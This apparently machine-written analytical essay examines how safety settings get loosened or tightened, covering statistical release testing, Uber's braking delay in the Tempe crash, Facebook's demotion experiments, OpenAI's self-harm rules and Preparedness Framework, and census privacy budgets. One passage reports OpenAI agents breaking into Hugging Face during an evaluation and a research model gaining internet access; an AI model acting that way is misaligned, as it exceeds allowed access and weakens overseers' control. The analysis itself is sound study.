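*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to make that allowance while leaving the final choice open. The developer lists the candidate settings in advance and assumes that each one breaks the limit until the data show otherwise. For each setting, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of a test result at least as good as the one observed if the true rate were right at the limit. The developer then corrects for the number of settings to determine which ones pass.

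The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides δ by the number of versions tested. With 50 versions and a δ of 5%, each version must have a p-value of 0.001 or lower to pass. The chance that any unsafe version passes is then at most 5%. The team can release any passing version, including the most capable, and can use the same data to choose it.

For a limit of 1%, the rules compare as follows:

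| Rule | Harmful answers allowed in 2,000 | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.5% passes | Fewest prompts that can pass any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate within the limit | 20 | over 99% | 1 |
| Confidence bound, one version | 12 | 79% | 299 |
| Bonferroni correction, 50 versions | 7 | 22% | 688 |

Testing 50 versions instead of one raises the minimum number of prompts by a factor of only about 2.3, a small increase for the freedom it gives the team. The greater drawback is how many safe versions the team has to discard. If the pool contains ten or more versions as safe as the one in the table, at least one will probably pass, though it may not be the one the team wanted.

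Fixed-sequence testing rejects fewer safe settings than a correction for multiple tests when the developer knows roughly which settings are safer. With a classifier threshold, for example, the developer starts at the strictest value and tests each looser one, stopping at the first that fails. The developer has to fix this order before looking at the test data. Every test can then use the full δ of 5%, so the allowance stays at 12 harmful answers. No correction is necessary because an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This search stops when a setting fails a safety test, whereas Turner and colleagues stopped loosening their setting when the robot became useful.

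### Rare harms, new users and attackers

No statistical correction can make up for a lack of data. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 prompts, a team testing one version would need about 300,000 prompts without a single case. A team choosing among 50 versions would need about 690,000 for each version. It would be hard to write that many realistic and distinct requests about biological weapons, and harder still to check the answers. A developer that sets a limit this low therefore needs some other kind of evidence to show that its model meets it.

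The guarantees also assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. Black and colleagues trained income-prediction models on data from California and then tested them on data from Tennessee. The model that looked fairest in California had a gap between men and women of 3.3 points there and 11.5 points in Tennessee, where a different model was the fairest. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, when the versions' relative performance kept changing, the policy that checked every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while keeping the first version would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states more generally that such procedures control errors only if the data come from one unchanging source.

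Attackers deliberately break the assumption that prompts in use resemble those in the test, because they look for prompts on which the model fails. A version that answers 0.5% of test prompts harmfully might answer nearly all of them that way once somebody finds a jailbreak, and the confidence bound would still be correct for the original prompts. Developers can include known attacks in the test, but not attacks invented after the release.

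## How deadlines, engagement figures and rivals change the settings

A team choosing among many versions of a system often picks the one that best meets a target set by others in the company, such as a launch date or a usage figure. Companies seldom publish how they turned such a target into a specific setting. The best-documented cases come from a crash investigation, leaked documents and lawsuits, and some of these sources are much more reliable than others.

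### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

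The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or for a jerk, the rate at which braking increases, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the human operator could take over, although no alert told the operator to do so. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

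Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Like a higher classifier threshold, the delay reduced false positives but increased misses.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the other settings mattered too. It assumes that the brakes responded at once, that Herzberg was still in the car's path, and that braking stayed capped at 7 m/s².

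| Rules in force from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Uber's design, with the one-second delay | 39 mph (recorded) |
| No delay, braking allowed to soften a crash, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| No delay, braking allowed to soften a crash, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |

Under the original jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, so removing the delay would have achieved little by itself. Passengers feel jerk as a lurch, so limiting it makes the ride more comfortable, but here the limit would also have determined how fast the car was going when it hit someone. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20.

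Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could confuse each other, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers solved both problems by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing which system had priority, which Uber could have done earlier.

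The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. The design relied entirely on the operator in emergencies. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars but removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator wasn't watching the road.

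### What insiders said about the motive

In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. It reported that in November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a new goal of at most one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Within weeks they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention passenger comfort or the demonstration.

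Managers were also planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, around April 2018. Insiders said the unit's leaders feared he would cancel the project and wanted to show him progress. Business Insider's full investigation says the decision about the brakes "may have been" partly an attempt to please him. A shorter article by Matousek and Bort, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, drops the "may" and so makes a firmer claim than the reporting supports.

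The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave a safety reason in their email. They argued that a sudden stop or swerve could cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. This is plausible, because other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, though those collisions may have had other causes.

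Holding back the brakes could smooth the ride and reduce rear-end crashes, so the engineers may not have felt that they were giving up safety for the demonstration. But the target still gave them a reason to brake less, because any needless stop could use up the one bad experience allowed per ride, while a failure to brake for a pedestrian would show up only when someone was in the road and the operator failed to step in.

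Soon after the crash, Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relayed a report from The Information that Uber had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects, and one from Ars Technica that the company was rushing to carry paying passengers by the end of the year. The NTSB confirmed that the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It remains an allegation that anyone chose that rule for comfort or speed.

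Uber also measured progress partly by how far its cars drove without human help. Operators who knew that every intervention worsened this figure had a reason to wait a little longer before taking the wheel. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Former employees also blamed bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had received these bonuses, and it has since abolished them.

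### Facebook's demotion experiments

Facebook explicitly linked a usage figure to a setting in an internal document. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to move the worst posts lower in people's news feeds.

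The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. In its summary, the team called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said the decrease had motivated a different approach. The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it.

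Facebook's team ended up with the reverse of a cost limit, reducing harm as far as it could without letting usage fall. Under that rule, the remaining harm depends on how much people engage with harmful posts.

The change also shows how a safeguard can look stronger while becoming weaker. Suppose the first version cut views of the worst 10% of harmful posts by 80%, and the second cut views of the worst 30% by 20%. If every post had the same audience, the first would remove 8% of harmful views and the second only 6%. But the second would demote three times as many posts, so a company that reported only that number would appear to be doing more.

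The second version has some merit, because a larger set of posts probably includes more that the model has misjudged, and a light penalty does less damage to those. The approved version was also stricter than having no demotion, so Facebook gave up part of a possible improvement but did not remove an existing protection. However, the reason recorded in the summary was the fall in sessions.

A Facebook spokesman said that the company never changed the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority over decisions. The first claim could be true even if usage was the deciding factor among several. Whether the sources had authority doesn't affect the written summary, which the reporters had seen. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the drop in sessions or for the extra harmful posts, so readers can't judge how much of one Facebook traded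 for the other.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

A written rule can act as a safety setting in a chatbot, because developers train and test the model against it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about killing himself. His family sued OpenAI. In October they added the claim that the company had weakened its self-harm rules before he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes three versions of the rules.

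| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, but the model must not encourage or enable it |

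The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision". eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the case but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users. The quoted rules show that the wording changed but not why OpenAI changed it.

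The scope of the old rule is also open to argument. The *First Amended Complaint* describes it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text it reproduces defines the category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says he has suicidal thoughts isn't asking for such content, and a bare refusal could leave him more alone. The 2024 wording may have fixed an over-cautious rule for him, but when someone asks about methods, a model that has learned to keep talking may be more dangerous than one that refuses.

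Only tests on long conversations could settle which effect was larger. According to the complaint, OpenAI's later safety report on GPT-5 suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm instructions one prompt at a time, with a score of 100%. In conversations with several turns, the same model scored 73.5%. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain some of that gap, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its safety training can degrade in long exchanges. The safeguard can therefore weaken during a conversation while the written rule stays the same, and an instruction not to end the conversation would keep a user talking as this happens.

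The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and never stopped a conversation. If so, changing the classifier's threshold would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not set the system to respond strongly enough to a high score.

The complaint also says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that months of planned safety testing shrank to a week. This account rests largely on press reports and remarks by former staff. A shorter test doesn't change any settings, but it makes a bad one harder to detect. With 50 prompts instead of the 299 in Kaur's calculation, a test would catch a 1% rate of harmful answers only about 40% of the time.

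In October 2025 Altman publicly announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He also promised a more human-like personality for users who wanted one and erotica for verified adults, and denied that the aim was to maximise usage.

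Altman was more open about this change than is usual, and treating adults differently from children could reduce false positives without exposing the people most at risk. But his post gave no figures for false positives or false negatives. The Raine family disputes the post's premise, arguing that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive and had left GPT-4o available to minors.

The engagement claim has since spread. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. These are allegations, and the eight suits shouldn't count as eight separate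 findings, because the states use the same lawyers and much of the text is identical.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information supporting its claim to be more protective. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to shifts among frontier developers.

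The reasoning is that a strict safeguard achieves less when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, though how much less depends on how attackers behave. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 80% of attempts, and OpenAI lowers its own rate from 99% to 85%, which is still stricter than the rival's. If each attempt is independent, this raises an attacker's chance of success from 21% to 32% with one try at each system, and from 90% to 98% with ten tries at each. The added risk is smaller for persistent attackers because they would probably have beaten the rival's system anyway. OpenAI's own leaders make the final judgement, on the advice of an internal safety group.

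The requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits how far the company can loosen its safety settings in response. It doesn't prevent several developers from each choosing settings only slightly stricter than the weakest developer's. Each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk, even if the changes together added a lot.

Rivals can also affect ordinary releases, though less visibly. When the safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The section on that decision does not repeat the promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

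The promise covers only severe harms. Under this policy, a company that made its chatbot flirt more or refuse less because a rival's was gaining users would not have to acknowledge the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written partly for European law, says the company will continue to use and revise the older policy, so its conditions can change.

### When settings get stricter

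Pressure can also tighten settings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Pauses like these delay the next model, so OpenAI was willing to accept delays for stricter settings.

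Uber changed most of the settings involved in the Tempe crash. It shortened the one-second delay in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. It allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, kept the Volvo's factory system on, put a second person back in the car, and cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25. Uber reported no rise in false alarms. This weakens the case for the original delay only slightly, because the software had also improved and the cars were driving slowly around a one-mile loop.

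A few days after the 2020 US election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to a stricter setting that the company had planned in advance, which gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so, according to Roose and colleagues. Some employees asked to keep the change, but an executive said that the company had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook later made other changes that lasted longer. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* says that the company gave comments and shares less influence on what people saw, after internal studies found that removing some engagement incentives reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation and violent content.

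Uber and OpenAI each tightened settings after a visible failure, while most of the loosening described here followed figures that managers saw routinely. This fits the fact that usefulness is measured more routinely than harm, but a handful of cases can't establish a general pattern. The known cases also overrepresent loosening, because accidents and lawsuits expose loosened settings, while nobody investigates a team that made a filter stricter and had no accident.

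### Gradual drift or a single decision

People often explain this kind of weakening with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance". She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle came home safely each time, and damage that had once seemed alarming became an accepted risk. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules and did not think they were being reckless. Her idea therefore requires a series of warnings, in which explaining and accepting one makes the next easier to accept.

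Facebook's choice of the weaker demotion doesn't fit this pattern because it was a single decision. A team tested a stronger setting, recorded why it was unwelcome, and got approval for a weaker one. Launching the April 2025 GPT-4o update was also a single decision, although discounting testers' unease could become a habit.

Uber's suppression of hard braking was also a deliberate decision, announced and explained in an email. Its lax supervision of operators looks more like drift. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, yet supervisors rarely watched the in-car camera recordings. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and notes that people watch a system less carefully when it seldom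 fails.

One engineer told Business Insider that teams at Uber often did not know when another team had disabled a feature, a problem that fits neither description. Each team could then make a defensible change while assuming that some other safeguard was still in place. Protection can disappear this way without anyone growing used to a danger, because nobody sees all of the changes together.

OpenAI's self-harm rules are the hardest case to classify. OpenAI deliberately revised them twice in nine months, and the changes resemble gradual drift because each moved further from the 2022 refusal rule. Planned changes count as normalisation only if staff saw signs of harm in between and came to accept them. The Raine family alleges "on information and belief" that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after the 2024 change. That legal phrase means that plaintiffs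 think a claim is true but have not yet been able to prove it.

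## Privacy-loss parameters and their public registry

Pressure on a safety setting is easier to track when the setting is a single number with an exact meaning and its owner publishes each change. Differential privacy, a method for protecting people whose data go into published statistics, comes close to this. Its main setting is the privacy-loss parameter, ε (epsilon). A larger ε makes the statistics more accurate but weakens the protection, so people who use the statistics tend to ask for a larger ε.

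### What ε guarantees

A differentially private program adds random noise to its results. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. The program M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Joining a dataset can therefore multiply the probability of any result, and of anything that follows from it, by at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of paying more for insurance if she stays out of a health survey. With ε at 1, taking part can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε at 10, the guarantee would allow it to rise above 99.99%, though her real risk may be far smaller.

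For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, a count of people with diabetes would be off by 10 on average. That hardly matters in a city with 5,000 cases, but it ruins the figure for a village with 20. At an ε of 1, the average error falls to 1, so people who study small places have the most to gain from a larger ε.

Every published result weakens privacy protection a little, and the values of ε add up. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, explain that an organisation can limit the total by setting a privacy budget. A budget of 2 would cover two calculations at an ε of 1, or one at 1 and two at 0.5. After that, the organisation has to stop using the data.

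### The budget for the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after testing an attack on its own 2010 statistics. Its chief scientist, quoted by Dwork and colleagues, said the Bureau had used published tables to reconstruct a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. By linking those records to commercial data, it confirmed the identities of 52 million people, 17% of the population.

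The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) set the goal of using the lowest ε that would support users' legitimate needs. Turner and colleagues similarly advise loosening a robot's penalty until the robot becomes useful. Under such a rule, the final value depends on how much accuracy users can show they need.

| Data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test release, October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
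| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, set in June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

Two Census Bureau documents give different starting values of ε for housing data. The Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives 0.5 for all four of the earlier test releases. Both give 4.0 for data on people. The rise from 4.0 to 17.14 multiplied the worst-case factor, e^ε, by about half a million.

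It would be unfair to describe all of that as loosening, because the Bureau never proposed 4.0 as the final value. It deliberately set the early releases to favour privacy. The Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase* explains that it kept their budget roughly constant so that any gain in accuracy from one release to the next had to come from a better algorithm. In the terms used for AI systems, the Bureau looked for a better trade-off curve before moving along it.

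Data users complained that the fourth release, in November 2020, still had unacceptably large errors in tables they relied on. The Bureau replied that the fixed budget was the cause and that future releases would have a larger one. Its staff then ran the system more than 600 times on 2010 data to tune the settings. In April 2021 the Bureau announced two versions of the new test data, one with the old budget and one with the new, so that users could see how much the increase had helped.

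The noise added at the April budget was trivial for county totals, but much less so for census blocks, the smallest areas. It changed a county's population by an average of 5 people, while the Bureau estimated that ordinary counting errors in 2010 had left an average uncertainty of 960 people per county. For blocks, the noise averaged 3 people and the uncertainty from counting errors averaged 6.

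In June, the Census Bureau (2021) reported that users were still concerned about reduced accuracy for tribal areas and about bias between large and small places and between diverse and uniform ones. They also wanted better figures for race, small towns and vacant homes. The Bureau addressed some of these concerns by changing the algorithm and others by increasing the privacy-loss budget. Because it made both kinds of change together, the announcement doesn't show how much each improved accuracy. The Bureau refused a few users' requests for nearly perfect data on individual blocks, which it said would make effective privacy protection impossible.

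Every request on that list was for better statistics. This is unsurprising, because researchers notice wrong counts, but people don't notice when their records become easier to identify. The Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, said the decisions struck "the best balance" between usable statistics and the legal duty to protect respondents.

AP's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* reported that critics thought the method still sacrificed accuracy for confidentiality, and that the dispute led to a lawsuit. The mathematics supports the opposite objection, that the method protects confidentiality too weakly. Dwork and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a large ε can amount to "privacy theatre", in which an organisation uses the technique so weakly that it protects almost nobody. They were not writing about the final census budget, but at its ε of 19.61, the factor e^ε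 is over 300 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little.

The Census Bureau's best answer is that it divided the budget among many tables and levels of geography, so an attacker who uses only a few tables faces far more noise than the total budget suggests. Testing is needed to show whether an attacker who combined them all would succeed. When the Bureau added budget for a later, more detailed file in 2022, it reported that it had checked the protection both analytically and empirically and found it comparable to that of the previous test version. The announcement gives no figures for those checks.

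In June 2026 a Trump administration order banned the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy (Wang, 2026, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reported that officials had conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned that figures on race and ethnicity could be among the losses. Removing the safeguard may leave users who asked in 2021 for more accurate race and ethnicity figures with fewer figures of any kind.

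### Apple's daily total

Apple began using differential privacy in its operating systems in 2016 but, unlike the Bureau, did not at first disclose its values. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked them out by examining the macOS software. Each piece of data that a computer sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, which sounds strict, but the software allowed a total of up to 16 per day.

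Apple later documented its settings. Damien Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, converts them to daily values of ε: 2 for health data types, 4 for emoji, 8 for search hints, and 16 for learning new words. An ε of 4 a day could add up to 120 over a month, so nobody can judge a value of 4 without knowing whether it covers one message, one day or a lifetime. Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the data, and Desfontaines thinks accounting for this would give a stronger guarantee.

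### The proposal for an Epsilon Registry

Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to publish that kind of detail in a shared database they called the Epsilon Registry. They based the idea partly on telephone interviews in 2016 with 11 people at seven organisations, which were all the ones they then knew to be using differential privacy. Three of the organisations were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

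The interviewees had no agreed way to choose ε. One organisation was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year, while another had an overall budget of 0.1 and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. Some teams ran simulations until they found a value that made the results accurate enough for a product or business goal. Others looked for the ε that would match an existing system's accuracy.

One team worked in the opposite order: it estimated how an attacker might identify people, set ε to prevent that, and only then checked the accuracy. The results were more accurate than it needed, so it reduced the amount of data it sampled. Dwork and colleagues found that this was the only approach that put privacy ahead of usefulness. They don't say how many teams used each method, and their study covers only seven organisations, but the interviews are rare direct evidence of how engineers set a safety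 parameter.

Privacy budgets were also hard to defend inside an organisation. One interviewee said it was difficult to tell non-technical colleagues that the budget had run out and the system could answer no more questions.

Each entry in the proposed registry would have seven parts:

- the paths by which one person's information could reach somebody else
- the granularity of the protection, such as one film that a person watched or the person's whole viewing history
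- the ε for each protected item
- the burn rate, meaning how fast a person's privacy loss builds up over time
- the total loss, if any, at which the organisation retires the data
- the variant of differential privacy
- the justification for all these choices, including how the organisation tested its assumptions

A registry entry that included the burn rate would have shown readers Apple's total daily privacy loss without their having to reverse-engineer the software. Having to justify the parameter would make it awkward for a firm to pick a number that merely seemed small enough.

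Dwork and colleagues expected disclosure to help engineers learn from one another's choices and to let experts call out firms that advertised differential privacy while using a very large ε or a budget that kept resetting. Disclosure would be easy, since a firm already knows its ε, and it would not expose anybody's data. But they doubted that firms would volunteer, because vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones, so they proposed a law to require disclosure.

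There is some evidence that outsiders use such details. A paper on sharing smart-meter data from the company OhmConnect reported an ε of 0.843 and gave its method, in which Desfontaines found that one step used the wrong formula. The correct value was 4.72, which raises the worst-case factor from about 2 to about 112. A paper on Google's mobility data did not state clearly what its guarantee covered, and its authors published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out. Publicity led to a correction in both cases, but neither case shows that it led an organisation to choose a smaller ε.

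### The registry that followed

Desfontaines began his list in 2021 as a stopgap. In 2024 the privacy company Oblivious started a more systematic database, and OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard, helped develop it. The registry opened in September 2025 and had over 30 entries by December, according to Altman and colleagues.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed to host a public registry of differential privacy deployments. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, including a draft entry format with about 30 fields in three tiers. Tier 1 covers the basics, such as who publishes the data and why. Tier 2 adds the unit of protection, the privacy-loss parameter ε, and whether the organisation will publish once or repeatedly. Tier 3 covers the reasoning, the software and any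 quantities published without noise. The tiers measure how much an organisation has disclosed, so a system with very weak privacy protection could reach Tier 3.

A Tier 3 entry also records any tuning on the real data and whether the organisation counted the resulting privacy loss. In differential privacy, trying many settings and keeping the best adds to the privacy loss, because the chosen setting can reveal something about the people in the data. The Census Bureau avoided this loss for its 2020 records by tuning on the 2010 ones.

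Anyone could submit an entry through GitHub, a website for sharing code. An editorial board of three to nine experts would approve it or send it back, and only approved entries would appear on the public site. The draft also requires at least six editors for any decision, so a board of three could not make one. Every field would show its source, which could be a peer-reviewed paper, an official publication, a signed statement from the organisation or something weaker, such as a blog post. NIST would keep the full history of changes, and revised entries would link to the differences.

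The registry's editors would check claims against an organisation's own documents without inspecting its software. If two editors confirm a claim this way, the entry can be labelled "Verified", even though the documents might be wrong. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a set of slides from February, states that the board does not evaluate the quality of a system. The slides give around August 2026 as the planned date for a NIST launch. In March, OpenDP's *References and resources* noted that the group was still revising the draft after public comments.

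### What practitioners made of it

In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) tested a prototype registry describing 21 real systems, ten of them at Tier 3. They recruited 16 people who had built or evaluated such systems. In sessions of about an hour, each participant thought aloud while examining a familiar system, picking a good one and a poor one, planning a new one, and looking for emerging norms.

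Participants rarely judged ε alone. They also considered what it protected, who could see the raw data and whether the project was worth doing. Several treated missing information as a bad sign, although the researchers had told them that the tiers did not measure quality. One assumed that any choice an organisation did not disclose was a worse one. If regulators and customers react the same way, organisations could benefit from disclosing their choices.

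The registry also influenced the values that participants would choose. One wanted to be among the strictest 5% or 10%, provided the results stayed accurate enough. Another would see having a smaller ε than a similar system as a sign of "doing something right". But two warned that people might copy values just because they were common. The registry could embarrass a firm with an ε of 16, but it could also lead a firm that was about to choose 2 to decide that 10 is acceptable.

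Participants had practical worries about disclosure. An entry takes time to write, critics or regulators could use it against the organisation, and it might reveal that a company collects sensitive data. One participant feared that organisations with weak protection would stay away if the registry encouraged rankings. Another pointed out that companies change their settings so often that entries would soon be out of date. Two said they would add their own systems to the registry.

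These reactions come from a friendly audience. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, most participants were experts in the field, and the team had helped build the tool it was studying. The sessions show how specialists would read a registry, but not whether companies will fill one in.

### What carries over to AI safety settings

An ε of 2 sets the same privacy bound for a phone keyboard as for a census, provided both use the same unit of protection and the same variant of differential privacy. The effect of a KL coefficient or penalty weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so these numbers can't be meaningfully compared across AI developers. A comparable registry for AI would need to list measured results beside each setting, such as misses and false positives on a shared set of prompts.

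Even ε needs some care, because many systems use a version of the guarantee with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. Desfontaines lists the census redistricting data under a related measure, ρ, with a value of 2.63. By the standard conversion formula, the same amount of noise corresponds to an ε of about 13.6 if δ is 1 in 100,000, and about 18.2 if δ is 1 in 10 billion.

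Large values are also hard to compare because ε describes only the worst case. Dwork and colleagues imagine a survey about flossing. One program publishes every person's name and answer almost unaltered, and another publishes only the total with almost no noise. Both could have the same very large ε, although the first grossly violates privacy and the second is nearly harmless.

Privacy-loss parameters differ most from AI safety settings in that their guarantee is mathematically proven. If the software is correct, the guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows or later learns. The losses from separate releases also add up by a known rule. A miss rate, by contrast, describes only the prompts tested. No formula gives the combined effect of loosening a refusal rule and raising a classifier threshold, so a developer who does both has to test the whole system again.

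The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, so an organisation can publish ε and its code without helping an attacker. The Bureau's older method, which swapped records between places, did depend on secrecy, so the Bureau had to keep its details confidential. AI filters are more like swapping, since a precise account of what a filter lets through would help people evade it. That risk is a fair reason to withhold the rules or the failed examples for the most dangerous subjects, but a much weaker reason to withhold an overall miss rate or the fact that a setting has changed.

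Granularity, the unit that a privacy guarantee covers, applies easily to safety measurements. A guarantee can cover each film or a whole viewing history, much as a refusal rate can be measured on single prompts or long conversations. GPT-4o's two scores on self-harm instructions differed in this way, and a registry entry that had to name its unit would have shown which score a company was reporting.

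The justification and the change history don't need a common scale. If a developer cuts β from 0.1 to 0.02, outsiders can't compare the new value with another company's, but they can still learn when it changed, what reason the developer gave, and how the same model did on the same tests before and after.

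## Disclosure rules and change control for safety settings

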